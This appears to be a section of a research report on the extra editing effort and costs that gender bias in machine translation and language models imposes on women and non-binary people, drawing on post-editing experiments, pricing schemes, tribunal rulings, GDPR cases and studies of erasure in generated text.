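For the ambiguous texts, editors corrected the same translation twice, once to refer to women and once to refer to men, so any difference in effort could not come from one set of sentences being harder. For the unambiguous texts, Google Translate translated the feminine and masculine versions separately, and the editors made sure each translation used the correct gender.

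The 88 participants were 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students. Each edited about 15 sentences into the feminine and about 15 into the masculine, so a slow or fussy editor affected both sides of the comparison. The researchers varied which gender came first. Nobody edited the same translation twice, because the second attempt would have been easier. The instructions specified the gender for each sentence and asked for light post-editing, meaning only essential changes. Participants did not know what the study was about.

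These are the results for each sample of 250 sentences, with times in hours and minutes:

| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, unambiguous biographies | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, ambiguous talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 | 226 | 58 |
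| Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, ambiguous biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 | 242 | 93 |
| German, ambiguous biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, ambiguous biographies, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 | 221 | 64 |

On average, the feminine versions took about 35 seconds a sentence and the masculine ones about 16. All the differences between feminine and masculine effort were statistically significant. According to the paper's summary, feminine translations needed four times as many edits, but its average HTER scores give a ratio of about 3.2.

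### Where the extra time goes

The gap arises because far more feminine sentences need correction, even though each takes less time to edit. Dividing the average times by the number of edited sentences gives about 40 seconds per feminine sentence and 64 per masculine one, and the masculine sentences took longer in all six samples. Feminine edits are largely small repairs, such as changing a word ending. When a translation is already in the right gender, an editor who changes it is usually fixing a clumsy or inaccurate phrase, which takes more thought.

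These times leave out the work of reading sentences that turned out to need no editing, which the researchers counted as zero seconds. On average there were 186 such sentences in the masculine versions and 29 in the feminine ones. If each took ten seconds to read and approve, the totals would be about 2:32 for the feminine versions and 1:39 for the masculine ones, or roughly one and a half times as long. The extra work is still substantial, but "twice as long" describes only the time spent on sentences that people changed and probably overstates the difference in a whole working session.

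The extra work also depends on how many gendered words a text contains. In the ambiguous Italian biographies, about 14 of every 100 words marked a person's gender, and the feminine versions needed 11 more edits per 100 words than the masculine ones. This suggests that editors had to change roughly four out of five gendered words. The talks had about 7 gendered words and 5 extra edits per 100 words. These estimates are rough because the researchers counted gendered words in human reference translations, not in Google's output. They still help in applying the results to other texts. A biography or CV has many words that describe its subject, while a long report on drainage may mention people only a few times. Savoldi and colleagues argue that bias would merely be harder to detect in such a report. The system might well be just as biased, but each page would need far fewer corrections.

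### When the English specifies the gender

The gap was smallest for the unambiguous biographies. The feminine versions took 36% more time than the masculine ones, and their HTER was 58% higher. By the same rough calculation, editors made about 3 extra edits for every 18 gendered words, so Google Translate evidently used "she" as a gender cue in most cases.

It is harder to explain why any gap remained, since the English text had already made the person's gender clear. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. It tested several English-to-Italian translation systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, to see whether the gender of the Italian job title changed with the pronoun. In most cases it did not, and the systems used the stereotypical gender for the job. When the systems did use the pronoun, they followed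 "he" more consistently than "she". Calling a housekeeper "he" often made the Italian job title masculine, but "she" was often not enough to make the title of a stereotypically male job feminine.

A woman who writes about herself in the third person and makes her gender unambiguous can therefore expect less correction work than a woman who writes "I", but still more than a man.

### Professionals and students

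The researchers used professional translators as stand-ins for ordinary users, because ordinary users might overlook words that needed changing and make the results hard to interpret. The students were a partial check on this choice. They were native Italian speakers with upper-intermediate English, all from one class, and they had twice as much time and a practice session beforehand.

The students finished faster than the professionals and changed less. The feminine versions took longer than the masculine ones by a similar amount in both groups, 1 hour and 41 minutes for professionals and 1 hour and 38 minutes for students, and the HTER gaps were also close, at 11.0 and 11.4 points. Savoldi and colleagues report that the gender gap "widened" among the students, from 178% more time for feminine versions to 330%, and from 202% more edits to 636%. These percentages rose because the students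 spent so little time on the masculine versions and made so few edits to them. Professionals also replaced an awkward rendering of "overseeing", for instance, while students mostly corrected only gender.

In both groups, the feminine versions took about 24 seconds longer per sentence. This is probably the experiment's clearest estimate of the extra time caused by the masculine default itself, because the difference was about the same in two groups that edited very differently. The estimate applies to short sentences of about 17 words, most of which name someone's occupation.

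The effort of correcting a translation depends on the gendered forms the text needs, whoever does the editing. A man who translates a reference letter for a female colleague has to change the same words she would. Savoldi and colleagues point out that the effort also falls on people who use feminine forms for mixed groups, as some writers do to avoid the generic masculine.

### What the corrections cost in money

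Many people pay a translator to correct a text. Savoldi and colleagues calculated what this would cost for the three Italian samples that professionals edited, which averaged 5,629 English words. They assumed a full translation rate of €0.09 a word. Agencies usually pay only a fraction of that rate for post-editing, since the translator does not start from scratch, and they commonly set the fraction in one of two ways.

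One method ties the rate to the amount of editing. In the published price scheme that the researchers used, the translator gets 35% of the full rate if the HTER is above 0 and no higher than 10, and 40% if it is above 10 and no higher than 20. The masculine versions had an average HTER of 4.60 and the feminine ones 10.92, which puts them in different bands:

| | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
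| Average HTER | 4.60 | 10.92 |
| Share of the full rate | 35% | 40% |
| Price per word | €0.0315 | €0.036 |
| Price for 5,629 words | about €177 | about €203 |

The customer pays about €25 (14%) more for the feminine version only because its average HTER, 10.92, is just above the threshold. At 9.9, it would have cost the same as the masculine version while still needing more than twice as many edits. If an agency priced the three samples separately, only the ambiguous biographies would cost more in the feminine, because the other two have an HTER of about 8.

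Bands can also magnify the difference. In the same scheme, a text that needs no edits costs 30% of the full rate, and one with an HTER between 30 and 40 costs 90%. If an agency priced the sentence about Leeds on its own, the woman would pay three times as much as the man. The €25 figure therefore illustrates how the cost reaches the customer and is not an estimate of what women generally pay.

The other method is a flat rate per word, which the agency sets in advance. At 35% of the full rate, both versions cost €177, so the customer pays nothing extra and the translator does the additional work for free.

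Savoldi and colleagues say that HTER-based pricing compensates translators for the extra work, but their measurements suggest that it does so only partially. Across the three samples, the professionals spent an average of about 2 hours and 43 minutes on the feminine versions and 1 hour and 32 minutes on the masculine ones. At HTER-based prices, they would earn about €75 an hour for feminine editing and €116 for masculine editing. At the flat rate, they would earn about €65 an hour for feminine editing. These hourly figures are too high because the times exclude reading unedited sentences, but adding ten seconds for each of those sentences would not reverse the order.

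Translators also complain about pay for post-editing in general. In *Sesgos invisibles* ("Invisible biases"), Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano (2025) quote one who says that research takes just as long when a text turns out to need few changes, so post-editing doesn't justify a large price cut. Another says that some texts take more work to post-edit than to translate from scratch, and that this drives down rates. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that poor pay could also lead translators to make fewer corrections than a feminine text needs, though they did not test this.

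### Why automatic scores are a poor guide

Experiments with dozens of translators are expensive, so developers usually measure gender bias with automatic scores. A common one is BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. To measure bias, researchers use two references that differ only in gender. For "I am a friend", the Spanish references would be *soy amigo* and *soy amiga*. If a system outputs *soy amigo*, it scores higher against the masculine reference than the feminine one, and the difference between the scores is the measure of bias.

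Savoldi and colleagues checked whether sentences with a large difference in BLEU also had a large difference in editing effort. A translation that favors the masculine has a lower BLEU score for the feminine but needs more feminine edits, so perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time per word, so differences in BLEU account for less than 4% of the variation in either measure. COMET, a newer score that uses a neural network to estimate quality, had a correlation of only −0.12 for edits. By comparison, the correlation between edits and time was 0.54.

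The scores also make the gap look small. For the ambiguous Italian biographies, COMET was about 4% lower and BLEU about 23% lower for the feminine, while editors made three times as many edits. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the scales differ and HTER starts from a low base, where even a few extra edits are a large percentage increase. Still, a developer who looked only at COMET would have little reason to suspect that almost every feminine sentence needed a correction.

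The experiment's design may partly explain the weak correlation. Because nobody edited the same translation twice, the feminine and masculine versions of a sentence always had different editors. One editor may have rewritten a clumsy phrase that the other left alone. Such differences largely cancel out over 250 sentences, but in any single sentence they can hide the effect of gender, which would weaken the correlation with any automatic score.

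The scores are more useful for comparing whole samples. Both BLEU and HTER show the smallest gap for the unambiguous biographies, the next smallest for the talks, and larger gaps for the ambiguous biographies in all three languages. A developer can therefore use BLEU to judge roughly which kinds of text cause more trouble, but it is a poor guide to which sentences a person will have to correct and does not indicate how long that will take.

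### Errors that nobody corrects

The participants in *What the Harm?* knew which gender each sentence needed and were told to check it. People who translate something as part of their work do not get this reminder.

Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano had 29 participants post-edit Spanish versions of news items from the European Medicines Agency. The texts had to be good enough to publish, and participants had no time limit and could look up anything online. One item mentioned the agency's executive director, Emer Cooke, who is a woman. DeepL, a commercial translation system, had translated her title as the masculine *Director ejecutivo*, and three participants left it that way. The paper gives the proportion as 30%, which would make sense if only about ten people had received DeepL's version of that item, but it does not say so.

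None of the three had formal training in post-editing, and one was a student intern, so they do not represent experienced professionals. But they were much better prepared than most users of free translation websites. All 29 participants also kept *expertos*, the masculine plural, for "experts". Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano count this as a failure to correct bias, because guides to inclusive language prefer *especialistas*, which can refer to any gender. Many translators would see nothing to correct, since the Royal Spanish Academy accepts the masculine as the general form.

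Savoldi and colleagues describe their results as conservative because they expect people with weaker language skills to find the corrections harder. That is plausible for a user who notices the problem and has to look up the feminine of *ricercatore*. But users who miss the problem spend no time correcting it, so measured effort could be lower among ordinary users even though they are worse off. Nobody has measured how often users notice the problem and how often they miss it.

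### Chatbots as translators

*What the Harm?* tested only Google Translate. Savoldi and colleagues left out chatbots because most people and companies still used standard translation systems at the time. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a chatbot since, and the 2025 and 2026 programs of the main specialist workshop on gender-inclusive translation list no such study. However, a good deal of evidence exists about the translations themselves.

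Language models also default to the masculine. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that two open models, Llama 2 and TowerBase, chose masculine forms about 85% of the time when the source gave no clue to a person's gender. TowerInstruct, a related model further trained to follow instructions, produced feminine forms in about a quarter of cases. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque and found that all the models preferred masculine forms, often even for jobs that mostly women do, such as housekeeper and receptionist, although nurses were an exception.

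In *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, Xu and Mendes (2026) compared dedicated translation systems with chatbots. They gave 120 English sentences to Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In each sentence, a pronoun showed that a person's gender did not fit the stereotype for their job, such as "she" for a mechanic. Google Translate gave the job title the right gender in 67.5% of cases, DeepL in 58.3%, ChatGPT-4o in 55% and DeepSeek-V3 in 51.7%. Overall, the systems were much less accurate for women than for men. The sentences were deliberately difficult, and all four systems have since been updated or succeeded, so the percentages are a poor guide to how ordinary text is translated today. The results do suggest that switching to a chatbot did not in itself remove the need for corrections.

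DeepSeek-V3 translated 116 of the 120 pronouns correctly but only 62 of the job titles. At least 54 sentences therefore paired a correct pronoun with a job title of the wrong gender. A Portuguese reader could easily conclude that "she" referred to the other person in the sentence. Correcting this means changing only a word or two, but the editor has to work out who did what, and HTER does not measure that effort.

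ChatGPT-4o was the only one of the four without a masculine tendency in these job titles, and it leaned slightly toward the feminine. Yet it was wrong almost half the time. If its errors affect women and men about equally, both have a lot to correct, but the difference between them, which *What the Harm?* measured, could be close to zero. A small gap between feminine and masculine editing is therefore a good result only if the total amount of editing is also small.

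Chatbots may also reduce the typing needed to correct a translation. In most post-editing software, someone who wants to change a person's gender still has to alter every affected word by hand, as Michal Měchura (2026) notes in *The past and future of Fairslator*. A chatbot user can ask for the whole text again in the feminine with one short instruction, but she would still have to know enough Italian to notice the error and read the new version to make sure that nothing else had changed.

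## Correction work and lost service for non-binary people

A woman can correct the Italian biography from Leeds by changing three words, but a non-binary author who wants neither the masculine nor the feminine has no standard form to change them to. One solution is to rewrite the sentence without marking gender, for example *Vengo da Leeds e lavoro nella ricerca*, "I come from Leeds and work in research". This takes six edits for a text of seven words, an HTER of about 86, compared with 37.5 for the woman's correction. It also loses the information in "born" and "became", because the usual Italian past tense of both verbs marks gender.

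The author could instead use the schwa, which some Italian writers put in place of a masculine or feminine ending, and write *Sono natə a Leeds e sono diventatə ricercatorə*. This takes three edits, so the HTER is the same as the woman's. But HTER does not measure the author's need to know about the schwa, work out how to attach it to a noun whose masculine and feminine differ by more than a vowel (*ricercatore*, *ricercatrice*), and accept that a conference organizer may take it for a typing error and change it back.

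Professional writers also misgender non-binary people. In *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*, Lardelli and Gromann (2023) studied Italian and German press coverage of people who had come out as non-binary. The articles were inconsistent and often wrong, and misgendering was more common in Italian than in German.

### Three ways to repair one German noun

German has several competing kinds of gender-fair language, meaning wording that either omits gender or explicitly includes all genders. These are the main options for "a reader":

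| Approach | German |
|---|---|
| Masculine | *ein Leser* |
| Feminine | *eine Leserin* |
| Neutral rewording | *eine lesende Person* ("a reading person") |
| Gender star | *ein\*e Leser\*in* |
| New grammatical gender | *einin Lesernin* |

Neutral rewording uses only existing German, such as the word *Person*, which is grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone. Finding a suitable phrase for every noun is difficult. German has no everyday neutral word for a secondary-school student, for instance, and repeating somebody's name to avoid a pronoun soon becomes clumsy.

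The gender star joins the masculine form to the feminine ending. This works well for *Leser* and *Leserin*, but less well for *Arzt* and *Ärztin* ("doctor"), because the feminine form also changes the first letter. Some writers use a colon or an underscore instead of the star.

A new grammatical gender adds a fourth set of endings to the masculine, feminine and neuter. *Lesernin* comes from the Sylvain system, which Cabala de Sylvain and Carsten Balzer published in 2008. Articles, adjectives and pronouns have to change with the noun, so "a Muslim actor" becomes *einin muslimischin Schauspielernin*. Other systems have different endings, and in one the same phrase is *einens muslimisch Schauspielens*.

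The approaches also differ in meaning. Rewording leaves the person's gender unstated, and the star includes everyone. Only the new endings can mark a particular person as neither a man nor a woman, as *Leserin* marks a woman.

### Six translators, three texts

*Gender-Fair Post-Editing* (2023), also by Lardelli and Gromann, reports what they believe was the first study of how people correct machine translations into gender-fair language. Six professional translators each corrected three German texts that DeepL had translated from English in July 2022. The texts were about 150 words long and came from news items about non-binary actors in television series. The translators had to use neutral rewording for the first text, the gender star or a similar character for the second, and a new grammatical gender for the third. A handout explained the options.

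DeepL had made errors in 26 of the 31 phrases that involved gender. It turned singular "they" into a plural, gave non-binary actors masculine or feminine nouns, and put mixed groups into the masculine. The translators therefore had to check and usually rewrite almost every reference to a person. Screen recordings gave these times, in minutes and seconds:

| Translator | Neutral rewording | Star or similar | New grammatical gender |
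|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:44 | 19:41 | 35:32 |
| 2 | 10:33 | 9:26 | 11:26 |
| 3 | 17:09 | 20:43 | 21:05 |
| 4 | 26:07 | 14:23 | 20:44 |
| 5 | 22:12 | 20:47 | 20:55 |
| 6 | 26:12 | 21:53 | 34:43 |
| Average | 19:59 | 17:49 | 24:04 |
| Average, seconds per word | 7.9 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The differences in time between the three approaches were not statistically significant, but a study of six translators is too small to show that the approaches take equally long. The higher average for the new grammatical gender comes mostly from translators 1 and 6, who needed about 35 minutes each. The medians are much closer, at about 20 minutes for the first two approaches and 21 for the third.

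The design also makes the approaches harder to compare, because every participant used the same approach on the same text, in the same order. Participants who were slow on the third text may have been slowed by the new endings, a difficult article or tiredness. Lardelli and Gromann acknowledge that the fixed order is a problem and suggest varying it in future.

The finished translations differed more clearly than the editing times. In the first text, the translators left one case of misgendering among 54 phrases, and in the second they left none. In the third they left six, all translations of "nanny", whose usual German equivalent, *Kindermädchen*, contains the word for "girl". They also made mistakes with the new endings in 35% of the passages that Lardelli and Gromann analyzed. Similar editing times therefore don't mean that the texts needed similar work, because the third still needed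 more correction when the translators had finished.

In interviews afterward, four of the six called the new grammatical gender the hardest approach. One had concentrated on it so much that there was "little attention left for the rest of the translation". Most found the star easy to apply, but four said they had to think of the masculine and feminine forms before combining them. Five would have preferred to mix the star with neutral rewording. They also applied the star inconsistently, ordering the articles differently and sometimes using a slash instead, so an editor who uses the star has to choose a convention as well as a word.

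Some of this difficulty probably comes from unfamiliarity. Five of the translators said they would need training to use a new grammatical gender. In a keynote at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, the linguist Sofie Decock reported that targeted training in non-binary language made interpreters significantly more fluent and accurate. Training also takes time, and ordinary users of translation websites are unlikely to get any.

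### Faster than translating, but still demanding

*Faster, but not less demanding* (Lardelli, 2025) compared post-editing DeepL's output with translating from scratch, which might be easier if DeepL gets nearly every reference to a person wrong. Twelve language professionals either translated or post-edited three English texts about non-binary actors, again with a different approach for each text. Post-editing was usually faster, but the participants found both tasks demanding, and there were no significant differences in the translation process. The number of mistakes in gender-fair language also differed only partly between the two.

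Six professionals who translated texts about the same three series without machine translation took a median of about 28 minutes with neutral rewording, 28 with the star and 33 with a new grammatical gender. Six others, who edited DeepL's output, took a median of 20, 20 and 21 minutes. The time saved was roughly a third, but this is only a rough guide because the two groups were different people and individual speeds varied widely.

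Post-editing is also usually, though not always, faster than human translation in ordinary professional work. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, examined records of 90 million words by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. The texts about non-binary actors seem to follow this pattern, probably because most words in an article have nothing to do with anyone's gender, and DeepL translated many of those well enough.

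Lardelli's book *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing* (2025) also reports on twelve professionals. It finds that new grammatical genders led to more on-screen activity and more perceived effort, and that people used them less successfully. For example, those who translated from scratch looked something up a median of about 25 times for the text with new gender endings, compared with four or five times for each of the other texts.

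Most of the translators in the 2023 study thought that DeepL's draft had helped, but only one said they would use machine translation for another assignment that needed non-binary language. If the others do avoid it, they will lose the time it saves, which is the kind of loss of benefit that Shelby and colleagues list among quality-of-service harms.

### Why these times cannot extend the masculine and feminine results

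In the experiment by Savoldi and colleagues, editors spent roughly 2 seconds a word putting German sentences into the feminine. The six translators in *Gender-Fair Post-Editing* spent between 7 and 9 seconds a word. The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't show that non-binary German takes about four times as much work.

Savoldi and colleagues recorded zero seconds for unchanged sentences, while Lardelli and Gromann timed the whole job, including reading and searches. Savoldi and colleagues also used separate sentences and asked for essential changes only. Lardelli and Gromann used whole articles, and several of their translators said their main difficulty was deciding how far to improve DeepL's style, which is unrelated to gender.

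The most important difference is that nobody edited the German articles as if the actors had been men or women, so there is no way to tell how much of the 7 to 9 seconds came from non-binary language and how much from ordinary editing. A study could settle this by giving similar editors the same article with "he", "she" and "they", but nobody appears to have run one.

Nobody appears to have timed non-binary people correcting text about themselves, whether in a translation, a chat or a transcript. Lardelli and Gromann tried to recruit a non-binary translator for their study and could not find one. One of the six who translated from scratch was non-binary, but was translating articles about somebody else. Someone who uses a particular set of endings every day might correct a text faster than these professionals did, but might also find it more tiring because the errors are about them.

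### When the same correction comes back

A translated biography needs correcting only once, but a chatbot or a program that summarizes meetings produces new text every day, and a correction may not carry over to the next document. Someone who uses "xe" can tell a chatbot this, but has to repeat it in each new conversation unless the product stores it. They may not see a summary that a colleague's software has written about them.

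There is good evidence that systems make the errors that create this work. The tests with a second person showed that open models often get someone's pronouns wrong once somebody else appears in the text, and almost every meeting involves more than one person. But nobody has measured how often non-binary users meet such errors, how many they correct or how long it takes, so the burden of repeated correction is a reasonable inference from test results.

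Correcting a shared document can require explanation as well as time. A non-binary employee who changes "she" to "they" in a summary sent to the whole team may have to explain why, including to people who did not know that the employee is non-binary.

### Forms with two options

In one documented case involving a form, a hair salon in Quebec asked customers who booked online to choose between a service for men and a service for women. A non-binary customer refused to pick either and so could not book online. The law firm Fasken explains in *A Verdict Making Waves in a Hair Salon* (2026) that customers without an online booking could still drop in, but they had to hope for a free slot and pay a higher price. The Quebec Human Rights Tribunal ordered the salon to pay the customer 500 Canadian dollars in moral damages.

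The salon had told the customer to choose either option because the stylist would adjust the service on the day. It later offered three free haircuts. The tribunal did not accept this as an accommodation, because the customer would still have had to give false information about themselves. It also held that the salon's lack of bad intent made no difference. In its view, the salon could have taken the booking by telephone or in person, or charged the online price without a booking.

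The owners disagree with the ruling and said they would seek judicial review. Co-owner Alexis Labrecque told Global News that the website offered only male and female options when the salon built it in 2023, and that the salon added another a few months later. Labrecque warned that any business that makes clients select male or female now risks a lawsuit. The customer, Migneault, called non-binary people "virtually non-existent in the legal corpus" and considers the ruling an important precedent.

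This is allocational harm even in the narrow sense, because the form controlled who got an appointment and the lower price. The technology was far simpler than a language model, and the harm is easier to prove than in translation because the customer can identify the appointment or price they did not get.

### Records that do not match

A wrong entry in a record can have the same effect later. The BC Human Rights Tribunal's *Recently released decisions* (2026) dates *Moses and others v. Lifelabs LP and another* to October 29, 2026. In that case, three patients complained about visits to medical laboratories in and near Vancouver in 2019, and the tribunal awarded them 32,000 Canadian dollars in total, plus other costs. CityNews's *B.C. lab ordered to pay $32K for misgendering transgender, non-binary patients* (2026) summarizes the tribunal's findings. One non-binary patient had to choose "male"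 or "female" to receive any service. One transgender patient could not get their gender marker updated. Another found the wrong gender on lab reports and then opted out of necessary cancer screening to avoid being misgendered again.

*A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork* describes the first visit in more detail, as The Advocate (2026) reported it. To settle what the record should contain, staff questioned Noa Moses about their gender near a waiting area, where other patients could overhear, and so disclosed Moses's gender identity to strangers. The staff also tried to call Moses's doctor to ask which marker to use. When they couldn't reach the doctor, they said they would not draw blood until Moses chose one.

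It is unclear whether software played a part. CityNews describes what staff required and what the records contained, but doesn't mention a program that rejected other entries. The orders it reports concern company policies, staff training and private spaces to talk. A 2019 presentation by the laboratory-quality program POLQM noted that most institutions lacked the policies, processes or technology to collect, store or display gender identity, but this was a general remark, not a finding about LifeLabs. The case is strong evidence that a wrong record can deprive a patient of medical care, but it should not be counted as a harm done by software.

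Tribunal member Theressa Etmanski accepted that sex may be medically relevant, but had no evidence that LifeLabs' requirement was medically necessary. The company might have argued that a laboratory needs to know a patient's sex to interpret some results.

Records also depend on one another, which can make a correction harder to obtain. An office will often change its own record only to match another, which may be held by an authority that does not offer the change. The BC Human Rights Tribunal (2026) dealt with a complaint from D Dodds, who wanted to change the marker on a provincial identity document from "female" to "X". Dodds alleged, at an early stage of the case, that this was impossible without a British Columbia birth certificate, which they did not have.

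An automated system can spread a misgendering error, for example by copying the wrong title from a customer file into every letter. It could also reject an application because two documents don't match. Dev and colleagues' example of software that fills in the wrong pronoun on a lease also describes a feared harm, not something that happened to a particular tenant.

### Moderation

The software that social media companies use to find abusive posts can mistake the way gender-queer people talk to one another for abuse. Rebecca Dorn, Lee Kezar and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, focusing on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted as names for themselves. Someone who cheerfully calls themselves by such a name isn't attacking anyone, although a stranger who uses the same word may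 be.

Dorn and colleagues built test texts from 109 templates that used slurs in non-derogatory ways. Gender-queer annotators judged whether each text was harmful, both when the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and when the writer did not. Five language models then judged the same texts. The models did worst on texts with signs that the writer belonged to the targeted group, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model flags harmless texts or misses harmful ones.

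The experiment showed the error in classifiers that are now more than two years old, using short constructed texts. It did not measure how many real posts platforms removed because of the error, which also depends on the removal threshold, human review and appeals. If a platform does delete such a post, the harm is allocational, like the harm from the salon's form, because the writer loses access to a service that other people can use. The correction work would then be the time spent on an appeal, and the post may have lost its audience by the time the platform restores it.

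### Who has to correct a record

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two ways to deal with a wrong gender entry. An organization can collect only the personal data it needs, so it may have to stop asking for gender. People also have a right to rectification, which requires an organization to correct inaccurate data about them when they ask. The Court of Justice of the EU applied each rule to gender in 2025.

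The first case, *Mousse* (C-394/23), began with SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online and made every customer choose *Monsieur* or *Madame*. Mousse, an LGBT+ association, complained to the French data protection authority. When the authority rejected the complaint, Mousse appealed to France's Council of State, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. In January 2025, the court ruled that a customer's title is not objectively indispensable for selling a ticket, particularly when the company wants it to personalize marketing, and that the company could greet customers without one (Court of Justice of the EU, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). According to the news-summary site Particle News, the judges accepted that some services, such as women-only sleeping compartments, may justify asking, and the Council of State then applied the ruling to SNCF Connect.

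This leaves no title to correct. But the legal route is slow. Mousse complained in March 2021, almost four years before the judgment, and the LifeLabs patients waited seven years for theirs.

*Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, concerned data that an authority already held. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian transgender man, partly on the basis of medical certificates about his gender identity, but had entered him in its asylum register as female. When he asked for a correction, the authority refused because he had not proved he had had gender reassignment surgery. The court ruled that the authority had to correct inaccurate data about gender identity, even though Hungary offered no procedure for legal gender recognition. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

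The organization therefore has to change the entry, but the person has to discover the error, make the request and provide evidence. The man in *Deldits* wanted a category that the register already had, and the court did not decide whether a state has to add a third category for non-binary people when neither existing option is accurate.

Neither case involved system-generated text. A stored meeting summary that calls a named employee "he" is also personal data, so the right to rectification could plausibly apply to it. But the employee would have to ask again for each new summary, which makes the right poorly suited to errors that software can repeat every day.

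Canadian tribunals reached similar results under human rights law, which treats the barrier as discrimination in a service. The person can receive compensation, but only after going without the service or being misgendered.

United States federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which is presented as "restoring biological truth to the federal government" and defines sex as an immutable classification as male or female. Federal forms that ask for a person's sex must offer those two options and may not ask for gender identity. The State Department stopped issuing passports with an "X", and in November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the department to apply the new policy while a lawsuit continued. Many states had been issuing driver's licenses with an "X", so a non-binary person could hold a state license marked "X"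 and a new federal passport marked "M" or "F", with no way to make the passport match.

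## How non-binary people disappear from text and data

Text and data can leave out non-binary people in ways that are harder to notice than a passport that offers only "M" or "F", because the result looks complete. Suppose a conference has ten speakers: five men, four women and Sam, who is non-binary and uses "they". The organizers run the speakers' biographies through software, and somebody later tries to work out from the results who spoke.

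### Four routes to invisibility

The masculine default hides Sam along with the women. If all ten speakers wrote in the first person and a translation system put their English into masculine Italian, a reader would count ten men. Better translation would help the women more than Sam. In a third-person text, a system that used feminine forms for every "she" would make all four women visible again, but standard Italian has no form it could use for Sam.

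Software can also replace "they" with "he" or "she", as GPT-4o did when it rewrote the message about Mrs. Thompson. The reader might then count five men and five women in a list that looks well balanced and shows no sign of an error.

A system can also read singular "they" as a plural. In an example from the survey by Dev and colleagues, Alice Smith plays for a soccer team, and "they scored the most goals of any player". Software that matches pronouns to people matched "they" to the team, so it credited the team with Alice's goals. Some software doesn't detect a person at all. The survey also mentions a name-recognition program that did not recognize "A Boyd" as a name.

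A classifier with only two gender labels can hide that Sam is non-binary without ever processing the biography. Genderify had two possible answers and needed only a name to choose one. Dev and colleagues object that it also assumed everyone was cisgender (not trans). If the organizers had used it to report on the diversity of their speakers, the report would have counted Sam as a man or a woman, whatever the biography said.

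This last kind of error is the hardest to detect. Anyone can find the errors in a bad translation by comparing it with Sam's own text, but a table of inferred genders has no original to compare it with. Test scores may not reveal the problem either. Katzman and colleagues, who studied software that adds descriptive tags to images, point out that a system can appear to apply gender tags perfectly even though no system can. That can happen when the people who prepared the test data used the same two labels as the system, because a wrong answer counts as right when it matches a wrong label.

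### The proposed cycle of erasure

Dev and colleagues suspect that omissions like these reinforce themselves. They propose a cycle with four steps:

1. Developers train language systems on text that treats nearly everyone as a man or a woman, and the output repeats the pattern.
2. People treat the output as a source of truth.
3. Writers adopt the pattern, as do other language models, so non-binary characters appear as stereotypes or not at all.
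4. The new text makes non-binary people even less visible, and the cycle starts again.

This cycle is a hypothesis. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns and tested how older models handled them, which is relevant to the first step, but they did not trace any text through the whole cycle.

The first step has the best evidence. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 texts from five models between August and November 2023, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts asked for stories of up to 100 words about American students, workers, friends, siblings or couples, and did not specify anyone's gender. Half of the prompts gave one character power over another. For the other half, the researchers calculated a representation ratio:

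$$R = \frac{\text{a group's share of the characters}}{\text{the group's share of the population}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a group appears as often in the stories as in US Census data. The median ratio was about 1.07 for women and 0.10 for non-binary people. For couples in which both partners were non-binary, the ratio was 0.04. Characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% of the total for every model except ChatGPT-3.5, where they reached 3.9% in the stories about students. Most characters with non-binary pronouns had names common among white Americans.

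The ratio compares slightly different things, because Shieh and colleagues counted pronouns and other gendered words in the stories but counted people in the population. A non-binary character called "she" would therefore have counted as a woman. This probably explains little of the gap, since most of the non-binary people Dev and colleagues surveyed used "they". A bigger reservation is that all five models have had successors, which may write different stories.

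Support for the second step is mostly indirect. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives psychological reasons to expect people to believe what chatbots write. A chatbot usually presents a single fluent answer with no visible author, and people tend to accept a claim as true once they have seen it often enough. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which weakens the point about authorship, and Chien and Danks did not test any of this on beliefs about gender. The argument is also harder to apply to omission, because a story without non-binary characters contains no false claim for readers to believe, though it might give them an impression of who exists. An experiment could ask people to estimate how common non-binary people are before and after reading a few dozen such stories.

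### Whether writers repeat what a model suggests

The third step is the easiest to test directly, and Baumler and Daumé (2024) came close to doing so in *When Stereotypes GTG*. They asked people to use a phone to continue seven short stories about characters such as a doctor, a detective and a newly elected president. Of the 414 participants in the final analysis, 340 saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and 74 saw none. The suggestions came from a language model instructed either to follow a stereotype (the doctor is a man) or to go against it (the doctor is a woman).

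In some of the stories, suggestions that went against the stereotype significantly changed what people wrote. For instance, when every suggestion pointed to a woman president, fewer participants wrote about a man, though most still did. The suggestions did not reverse the stereotype in any of the seven scenarios. Participants overrode suggestions against the stereotype much more often than suggestions that fit it.

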